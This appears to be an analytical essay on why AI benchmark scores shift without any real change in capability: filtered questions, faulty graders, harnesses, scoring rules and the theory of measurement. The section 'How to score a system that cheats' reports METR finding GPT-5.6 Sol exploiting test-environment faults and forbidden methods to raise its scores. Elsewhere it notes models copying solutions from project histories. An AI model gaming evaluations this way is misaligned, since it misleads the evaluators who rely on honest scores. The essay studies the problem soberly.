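In a simplified version of their model, with $n$ workers per image, a fraction $4/(n+4)$ of the new test's images effectively comes from the unfiltered pool. The 4 depends on an illustrative assumption about how image quality varies. The bias shrinks as workers are added but never reaches zero. The fraction is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

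Engstrom and colleagues then measured selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. In the original data, the new images had averaged slightly higher. After correcting for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained. Selection noise therefore accounted for about 8 points, or roughly 70% of the drop. The rest could reflect some overfitting or small differences between the two sets of images.

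Researchers have since tried similar experiments with language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart. The largest drop was 8 points, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k, for a small model called Yi-6B-Chat.

The closest recent equivalent uses programs to vary old problems instead of collecting new ones. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each problem into a template, a program that picks new values, and a program that calculates the answer. A problem about giving away 2 of 5 apples becomes one about giving away *k* of *n*. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on original problems and fresh variants. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, average accuracy fell from 84.46% on the originals to 70.25%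 on the variants, and every model did worse. The drop was half as large on the 2025 exam, which had been in circulation for less time.

New values may simply make a problem harder. This is a serious concern for AIME because its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. As a control, Cheng and colleagues used Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used. Its scores stayed essentially the same on fresh variants. Eleven of its 100 variants only restated the original problem, too few to hide a drop as large as AIME's. GSM8K scores didn't fall either, but that is weaker evidence, because GSM8K is so easy for these models that slightly harder numbers might make no difference.

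Familiarity is the best explanation of the AIME result, but 14 points is an uncertain estimate of the size of its effect. The exam has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to about four of them, and testing more models on the same problems doesn't make the problems more representative. If the estimate is about right, a model that had seen the 2024 exam could outscore an equally able model that hadn't by a margin that would normally count as substantial progress.

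### Questions chosen because models fail them

Test makers who want a hard benchmark often try questions on current models and discard those the models answer correctly. Suppose two equally able systems, A and B, each solve half of 1,000 questions, and their errors are independent.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 250 | 250 |
| **A fails** | 250 | 250 |

If the test maker removes every question that A solved, 500 questions remain. A scores 0% on them and B scores 50%. If A is last year's model and B is this year's, a chart of these scores will show an improvement of 50 percentage points, even though there was no real improvement.

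This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that A always gives the same answers. If A instead had an even chance of getting each question right on every attempt, it would score about 50% on a second run through the remaining 500, because the filter had only kept the questions it happened to get wrong, as in the coin example. The second assumption is that the questions A solves are independent of those B solves. If both solve the same 400 questions and each solves 100 that the other can't, B will solve only 100 of the remaining 500, or 20%. Filtering therefore also penalises systems that resemble the one the test maker used. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that such filtering could distort the ranking of models and could make the test unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filter.

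*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used leading AI models to filter its questions. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult academic questions, and contributors had to try each one on several of these models before submitting it. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and expert reviewers and the organisers reduced these to a public set of 2,500.

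These are the launch scores on the text-only questions, which all eight models could attempt:

| Model | Used in the filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

The models used to filter the questions scored above zero mostly because their answers vary from run to run. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. For example, some of the 5.6-point gap between o1 and o3-mini may exist only because the questions were filtered against o1 but not o3-mini. But Grok 2 scored only 3.2% even though it wasn't used in the filter, so either the questions were hard for that whole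 generation of models, or the models tended to fail on the same ones.

Akhtar and colleagues later found an 11.4-point gap among the five best systems, slightly wider than the whole range of text-only scores at launch. The filter matters less for comparing two later systems than for measuring progress since launch, because neither later system was used in the filtering.

Filtering also concentrates mistakes. If a question has a wrong answer key, a model that answers it correctly will be marked wrong, so the question will pass the filter. Suppose that 3% of 70,000 questions had wrong keys and the models were marked wrong on all of them. Those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed, before any expert review. Phan and colleagues had experts check the answers, and they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. Some of those disagreements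 will be the experts' mistakes, but a system that answered every question correctly might well score below 100%.

Using language models to remove faulty questions can make a benchmark easier. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studied a Dutch test in which a model should prefer the acceptable sentence in each pair. Removing the pairs that a language model had flagged raised the average accuracy of ten models by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random. Filtering by native speakers' ratings led to almost the same accuracy as filtering with the model.

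### Rolling tests and replacements

A rolling benchmark replaces its questions regularly so that systems can't train on them, but this also changes the standard for measuring those systems. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this trade-off for programming tests, where a fixed set allows controlled, repeatable comparisons but becomes more exposed to leaks every year.

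New questions can bias a comparison in either direction. For example, a system might score 60% on a test's spring questions but 50% on its autumn questions because the autumn ones are harder. A better system that would have scored 70% in spring might then score 60% in autumn, matching the older system's spring score, and the leaderboard would show no progress. If the autumn questions were easier, it would overstate progress. Running the older system on both sets would reveal the problem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) calls for this sort of explicit link between versions when people want to compare refreshed or repaired benchmarks over time.

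Some ways of updating a test would hide almost all progress. The Taiwan test's developers publish a difficulty figure for each question, so that others can select questions of medium difficulty for newer models and keep the test useful for telling current models apart. But if someone reselected the questions every year so that a typical model scored about 60%, the typical score would stay there however much the models improved. Phan and colleagues planned a rolling version of Humanity's Last Exam, with new questions added over time. Researchers would move to it once models approach the ceiling of the original. If the new questions have to be ones that the latest models get wrong, each update will lower those models' scores.

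Replacing a saturated test outright affects scores more predictably, lowering them at the changeover. Cheng and colleagues showed this by giving the same 16 models an original and a harder set of problems. They used a program to create harder versions of 14 AIME problems, had a model pick the hardest candidate for each, and corrected faulty ones after an expert audit. The models averaged 84.91% on the originals and 58.57% on the harder versions. Joining the two results into one series would show a 26-point decline, even though the models had not changed.

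The new test may also soon become too easy. SWE-Bench Pro was meant to replace SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a cleaned version with 642 tasks, on which the reported systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. Their scores varied more on a separate set of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the best system still missed only one. A replacement test can also make later progress look faster than it is. If its makers choose many tasks just beyond what current systems can do, a modest improvement may let systems solve a large share of them at once.

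### ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3

The ARC-AGI series has gone through two such changeovers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, designs every version to be easy for people and hard for AI.

| Version | The task | Human results | Early AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | About 30 seconds per task | About 20% (winner of the 2020 competition) |
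| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same format, with several rules or steps to combine | About 300 seconds per task | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Explore an unfamiliar game-like environment, without instructions, and work out how to win | People can solve every environment, most within minutes | Below 1% (frontier systems, March 2026) |

The foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the first change kept the format but required deeper reasoning. The designers also wanted fewer tasks that near-trivial methods could solve. The winner of the 2020 competition had relied on brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, so this change would probably hurt such a program more than a system that reasons about the puzzle. Subtracting a fixed number of points from everyone's score therefore can't account for the extra difficulty. The tenfold increase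 in human solving time also doesn't mean that the new tasks were ten times as hard for AI.

The step to ARC-AGI-3 was a much larger change, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the first major change of format since 2019. The earlier versions presented all the relevant information at once. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan across at least six levels. The score now depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so a system that finishes a level after a lot of trial and error gets less credit than one that understands it quickly.

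ARC-AGI scores can fall from one version to the next because the tests and the kinds of entrant change, even when no system has become worse. In the 2024 competition, which used ARC-AGI-1, a method that continues to train the model during the test reached 53.5% on the private tasks. The 2025 winner, a small model built for the competition, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and frontier systems then scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidence of a real decline in capability would be newer systems scoring lower on the same version under the same conditions. The foundation describes the aim of the series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, which it calls a moving target. A low score at the launch of a new version mostly means that the designers have again found tasks that people can do and current systems can't. Scores within a version can then rise quickly, as when GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%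 on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness.

Rising scores on the first two versions also need caution. The foundation believes that frontier models have trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. Its main example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test represents colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number although the prompt never mentioned ARC or explained the colour code. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that helped on the private tasks, which the model's developers could not see. The foundation proposes making private tasks differ more from the public examples, which would make practice less useful but would also make public scores a poorer guide to private ones.

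## Graders, running conditions and scoring rules that change

A system's score can change even when the system and the questions stay the same, if someone corrects the grader, runs the system in a better harness, or changes the credit given for unfinished answers. Of these three effects, that of a faulty grader is the easiest to calculate.

### How grading errors change a score

A grader can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If $t$ is the share of items that a system really solves, $a$ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

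$$\text{observed score} = t\,a + (1-t)\,b$$

Suppose a grader accepts 70% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. A system that solves half the items will score 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 36%, and a perfect system would score 70%. If the maintainers fix the grader so it accepts 95% of correct answers, the first system's score rises to 48.5%.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score if the true rate is 0% | 50% | 100% |
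|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 2% | 2% | 36% | 70% |
| Repaired | 95% | 2% | 2% | 48.5% | 95% |
| Lax | 95% | 20% | 20% | 57.5% | 95% |

The repair also makes later progress appear faster. According to the formula, the observed gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by $(a-b)$, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 6.8 points before the repair and 9.3 points after it. If systems improve at a constant rate, a chart that spans the repair will show a sudden jump, and progress will then appear 37% faster than before. If the old answers were saved, regrading them with the new grader removes both effects.

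Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can work backwards to the true rate, since $(0.36 - 0.02)/(0.70 - 0.02)$ is 0.5. But $a$ and $b$ may differ between systems. For example, a strict grader might reject any correct program that differs in style from the original programmer's. A system trained on the original might then have 90% of its correct answers accepted instead of 70%. It would score 46%, ten points more than an equally able system without that training, and no single correction would fix both scores.

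### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified grades solutions with hidden tests, many written by the programmers who made the original fixes. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks from an older set and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

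In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests requires a function name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covers a single fault, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time. A further 5.1% had other problems.

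The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely than others to be faulty. It represents 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If no system could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so faulty tests may explain much of the apparent slowdown.

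That ceiling isn't strict, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it knew about a later release of the software, which included a detail that the tests required but the task description omitted. A model with that knowledge can pass a task that an equally good programmer without it would fail.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 (27.4% of the 731) were classed as broken. Engineers, five to a task, reviewed them separately and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew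 its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

Systems can still pass some broken tasks. The best had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which they couldn't have done if 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass. Some tests were so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the audit doesn't show whether the faults made that rise look larger or smaller than it was.

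OpenAI conducted both audits, and because it sells coding models, it benefits if people blame the tests for those models' failures. But it had also created one benchmark and recommended the other, so the results reflect badly on its earlier judgement too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. That is another reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't confirm the 30% estimate.

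### Models as graders

When answers are essays or reports, evaluators often use another language model to grade them. The shares of correct and wrong answers that the grader accepts depend on the model and its instructions. In one test of office work, Artificial Analysis instructs the grader not to fail a report merely because the grader can't open the sources it cites. Without that instruction, a cautious grader might reject many good reports.

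On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three tests. GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgement, took over from GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had each marked one test. Most systems moved by less than a point on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2.

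The update was not a controlled experiment. The company revised the tasks and grader of a fourth test at the same time, so the effect of the new grading model alone could be larger or smaller than these figures. Averaging also hides changes in single tests, because a test that counts for a tenth of the index has to move by ten points to move the index by one. Still, Muse Spark 1.2 gained at least 1.7 points relative to most other systems, although the model had not changed. When an evaluator changes graders, such uneven effects matter more for rankings than the average change.

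Evaluators could avoid this by never changing the grader. Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1 to mark HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Its office-work test divides the pass-or-fail criteria among three models, but the same model always marks a given criterion, whichever system wrote the answer. This keeps comparisons consistent but preserves the grader's mistakes, and an old model may fail to recognise good work by a much more capable one. When changing graders, it is better to have the old and new ones mark the same saved answers and to publish both results for each system.

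### One system on several versions of an index

Changes to the tests in the index affected scores much more than the new graders did. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 points in early August 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis gave it 51 points on version 4.3, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 53. The top score fell by 10 points even though the best systems were improving. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later gave Astra 57 points on an index with a different set of tests. OpenAI had released a newer version of the model by then.

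Artificial Analysis applies each new version to all the models it lists, so the models on a leaderboard at any one time are comparable. But the gaps between models change from version to version. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Astra at first performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and added harder tests. Astra led Sol by 4 points on that version and by 6 points on version 4.3.

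Version 4.3 of the index replaced only two tests. Astra beat Sol by 19 points on the new Terminal-Bench, which makes up 10% of the index, and by 9 points on a new test of business workflows, which makes up 5%. Together these contribute about 2.4 points to Astra's lead. If the rest of the index stayed the same, the two old tests must have contributed very little to that lead, although rounding makes this calculation approximate.

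The larger gap may therefore be more accurate, if the replaced tests were close to saturation. Its size also depends on which tests the company chose. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, so an index that gave this test more weight would have shown a smaller lead.

### Is the harness part of the system?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from harnesses that differ in what they let the model retain. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

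| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but this hardly matters because the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort. Effort makes a large difference in the standard harness but almost none in the Provider Adapter harness, where even the lowest setting scores close to the maximum. The Provider Adapter harness also cost less to run, and it was the one used when Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

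OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness made its models look worse than they are. It explained that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and includes them in its products, so it thinks evaluations should use them too.

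This argument is good if the question is what a customer can get the product to do. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores, clearly labelled.

Identical conditions can affect models differently. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more in the standard harness than one trained to keep written notes. The standard score is still useful for comparing models in that harness, but the ranking may differ if each model uses its own developer's tools.

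As OpenAI says, no score belongs to a model alone, which makes it more important to state the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. The two scores come from systems that differ in both model and harness, so comparing them can't show how much the model improved.

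In the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. The 92-point difference could also be divided another way. If the adapter tripled Sol's 7.8%, roughly as OpenAI's settings did on the public games, Sol would score about 23%, and the harness would account for about 15 points and the new model for 77. The harness's effect depends on the model using it, so it can't be subtracted from every score as a fixed amount. Separating the two effects requires running both models in both harnesses.

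Safety evaluators need to know the most that someone could get a model to do, so they should use the best harness they can find or build. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run its own programs, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. This test shows what Astra can do with such tools, but it isn't a fair comparison with the people who tested the games, because they couldn't run code.

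### Credit for unfinished work

Astra's score on AutomationBench-AA, the business workflow test, also depends on how much credit a partly completed task earns. The test has 657 tasks, each with objectives that a program can check. The main score is the average share of objectives completed, but a task scores zero if the system does something the task prohibits. Astra scores 68.5% by this rule, according to Artificial Analysis, and 41.6% if only fully completed tasks count.

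The partial score is useful to someone who plans to finish the work themselves. A manager who wants to delegate a task without checking it needs the score for fully completed tasks. The choice of score may also affect the ranking. Grok 4.6 was 1.8 points behind Astra on the partial score, while the closest rival the company names for fully completed tasks is Claude Fable 5.1, 9.5 points behind. If each model is the runner-up on that score, changing the scoring rule reverses their order.

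A change in scoring rule can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose every task has five objectives, and a system completes each one independently with probability $p$. Its partial score is then $p$, and the share of tasks it fully completes is $p^5$.

| Partial credit | Full credit only | Gain in full credit from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | |
| 60% | 8% | 5 points |
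| 70% | 17% | 9 points |
| 80% | 33% | 16 points |
| 90% | 59% | 26 points |

If each row represents a year, the partial score rises by 10 points every year, while the full-credit score rises by more each year. Both columns describe the same systems, so the acceleration in the second column doesn't mean that the systems began improving faster. Real objectives are rarely independent, so the actual numbers would differ, but the two rules would usually still show different patterns of growth.

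Strict scoring rules can make nearly complete work look poor. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra led with 33.2%. With about 13 criteria per task, a system that met each one independently 92% of the time would get roughly that score. Astra probably meets a smaller share of the criteria than that, because failures tend to cluster in the same answers, but the share could still be far above 33%.

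Human results also depend heavily on the scoring rules. ARC Prize says people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true because the test scores players on how few actions they use. Only OpenAI's estimate is comparable with a system's percentage score.

### How to score a system that cheats

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a system gets the right result in a forbidden way. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task doesn't allow, to get a better score. It detected more cheating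 by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure is the most suitable rule for measuring how long a task can be before the model stops doing it properly at least half the time. But the result then depends on the model's tendency to cheat as well as its ability. Sol may have cheated on some tasks that it could have completed without cheating, which would make 11.3 hours too low. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as success and raised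 the estimate.

Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The missing data is one reason the interval is so wide, with an upper end equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get past the grader, which may interest security researchers but is weak evidence of its ability to do the intended work.

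METR's usual rule doesn't guarantee a fair comparison over time, even if METR never changes it. For a model that rarely cheats, the three treatments give nearly the same estimate. If Sol's successor has the same skills but cheats less, it may complete more tasks honestly, which would raise its time horizon. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in wording could change the estimate.

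METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions. The conclusion about Sol is reasonable as a judgement about one model, but it isn't independent evidence that progress stayed on trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

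## What a score permits one to say about order, differences and ratios

Suppose a benchmark's items, grader, harness and scoring rule all stay fixed for three years, and the best system scores 50%, then 80%, then 95%. The gains are 30 points and then 15, so progress seems to have halved. But there are other ways to write the same results. Statisticians often convert a success rate $p$ into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

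$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Another possible measure is the average number of questions a system answers up to and including its first error. For a system with accuracy $p$ and independent errors, this is $1/(1-p)$.

| Way of writing the score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per cent correct | 50 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 15 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
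| Questions up to the first error | 2 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 15 |

Every row ranks the systems in the same order and can be calculated from any other row, so all the rows contain the same information. Yet progress slows down in the first row, speeds up slightly in the second and fivefold in the third. Each row correctly describes its own quantity, so a claim that mathematical ability grew more slowly in the second period requires a reason to think that ability increases linearly with the percentage.

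### Scale types and meaningful claims

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. When its 19 members published their final report in 1940, they still disagreed, mainly about what counts as measurement. Stevens, a psychologist whose loudness scale had been the committee's main example, proposed a solution in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He sorted scales into four types by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies these types to AI.

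| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Perrier's AI example | Kind of claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Swap the labels | Type of architecture | A and B are of the same type |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Rank on a leaderboard | A is better than B |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | A hypothetical capability score from an item response model | A leads B by more than B leads C |
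| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Training time or energy use | A used twice as much as B |

Celsius temperature is an interval scale because its zero is arbitrary, while length is a ratio scale.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, define a numerical claim as meaningful if and only if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth or falsity the same. A false claim can be meaningful in this technical sense. "An elephant weighs less than a mouse" is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. If benchmark scores are only ordinal, "progress slowed" is not meaningful, because switching to log-odds keeps the order of the scores but can turn the claim from true to false. Two gaps can still be compared when one contains the other. The rise from 50% to 95% includes the rise from 50% to 80%, so it is larger on every scale that keeps the order.

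The rule also affects averages. Suppose system A scores 50% on one benchmark and 95% on another, while system B scores 70% and 80%. B has the higher average, 75% against 72.5%. If the scores are converted to log-odds before averaging, A has the higher average, 1.47 against 1.12. A leaderboard that ranks systems by their mean score therefore assumes more than order, even if readers only look at the ranks. Stevens thought that, strictly, psychologists should not calculate means from ordinal scales, but he saw no point in forbidding it because the results were often useful. He warned that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

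Statisticians have objected to treating the scale types as strict rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticised the designers of statistical software for using the types to guide users, which they thought ignored the early criticisms of Stevens and decades of work on data analysis. Suppes and Zinnes had themselves cautioned that whether an operation is allowed on a given scale depends on the whole claim being made.

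Stevens's 1959 version of his table of measurement scales, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists counts under ratio scales and raw scores under ordinal ones. Both entries are reasonable for a test score. A system with 80 correct answers has twice as many as a system with 40, but that doesn't mean it is twice as good at mathematics.

### When numbers can represent differences

Under the representational theory of measurement, researchers who want to establish that a scale has real intervals start with relations they can observe without numbers, then work out which numbers, if any, would represent those relations.

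Length is the standard example. One can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and join rods end to end. Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901 worked out what must be true of these operations for lengths to add like numbers. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give the conditions in modern form. The order and grouping in which rods are joined must not affect the total length. If one rod is longer than another, it must still be longer after both gain the same extra piece. Joining a rod to a copy of itself must make a longer rod, and enough copies of even a short rod must match any other. With a further technical condition that guarantees small enough rods, these conditions fix the length of every rod once a unit is chosen, so length is a ratio scale.

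The abilities of two AI systems can't be added the way lengths are added by laying rods end to end. Running two copies of a system, for example, doesn't double its mathematical ability. Psychologists had the same problem with people, and by the 1940s a number of physicists and philosophers had concluded that psychology had no adequate basis for measurement. Luce and Suppes think these critics were right that the methods of physics mostly didn't suit psychology, but wrong that no other method could work.

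Additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964, is the alternative most relevant to tests. David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed it in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Rizza (2025) describes the results in that series as much more sophisticated and flexible than the theory's early work. The method needs two factors that jointly produce an outcome, and it uses only the order of the outcomes. On a test, the factors are the system and the question, and the outcome is the chance of success.

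| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak system** | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| **Middling system** | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| **Strong system** | 60% | 70% | 90% |

In this invented table, the stronger system does better on every question, and the order of difficulty is the same for every system. Additive measurement requires both conditions, but they aren't sufficient. The weak system does better on the medium question (30%) than the middling system does on the hard one (25%). If ability and easiness add up, the step from hard to medium must be larger than the step from weak to middling. The middling system also does better on the easy question (75%) than the strong system does on the medium one (70%), so the step from medium to easy must be larger than the step from middling to strong. Together, these results imply that the step from hard to easy is larger than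 the step from weak to strong, so the weak system should do better on the easy question than the strong system does on the hard one. But the weak system scores 50% and the strong system 60%, so no assignment of abilities and difficulties on a common additive scale can reproduce the table.

If the strong system had solved the hard question 45% of the time, the table would have passed this test, which measurement theorists call double cancellation. If a large and finely graded set of systems and questions passed this and the related tests, we could use just the order of the success rates to place the abilities on an interval scale. Only the scale's unit and zero would be a matter of choice.

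Small sets of objects leave much more freedom in choosing the numbers. Suppes and Zinnes give an example with three objects, where the gap between the second and third is known only to be larger than the gap between the first and second. If the first two objects are at 1 and 1.5, the third could be anywhere above 2. With 20 or more objects and no extreme gaps, ranking all the gaps by size can nearly determine the numbers.

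Checking the conditions on AI systems would take a lot of data. With 100 attempts per cell, the standard error of the difference between 50% and 60% is about 7 points, so the violation in the table could easily be due to chance. More fundamentally, one model may be better at programming and another at law. Perrier points out that systems may then have no complete order, in which case a single scale of capability might not exist.

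### The argument that scores give only order

Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can rank AI systems but can't size the gaps between them. His argument has these steps:

1. Claims that AI progress is speeding up or "hitting the wall" compare differences in capability, so they need an interval scale of capability.
2. A score measures the share of questions answered correctly, but people use it to judge something else, such as skill at software engineering.
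3. Two links connect them, one from the score to what the test measures and one from that to what people care about. Order can survive loose links, but differences survive only if both links are close to being laws.
4. Nobody has found links that tight for AI benchmarks, and a point may be worth far more in one part of a scale than in another.
5. Scores therefore support claims about order but not about the size of gaps.

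Equal gains in score can have very different practical value depending on the job. An autopilot that gets 99% of its control inputs right is useless, so nearly all the practical value lies in the last fraction of a percentage point. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs could transform the world even if it succeeded in only 1% of its attempts, and raising that rate would matter less.

The third step's conclusion about order is slightly too strong. A positive correlation between scores and ability makes a higher score evidence of higher ability, but it doesn't guarantee that the higher-scoring system in any particular pair is more able, because a system that has memorised leaked questions can outscore a better one.

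The fourth step matters most, because we can know something about the relationship between score and capability without knowing it exactly. Lewis accepts this and thinks people can often put large gaps in order. For example, they can judge that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. People can likewise judge that a system which goes from failing at primary-school sums to proving research theorems has improved more than one which gains a point on an exam. These judgements go beyond what an ordinal scale strictly allows. They don't help when comparing 30 points with 15, because per cent and log-odds are both reasonable scales and give different answers. Lewis's conclusion therefore holds for the moderate accelerations and slowdowns that people mostly argue about.

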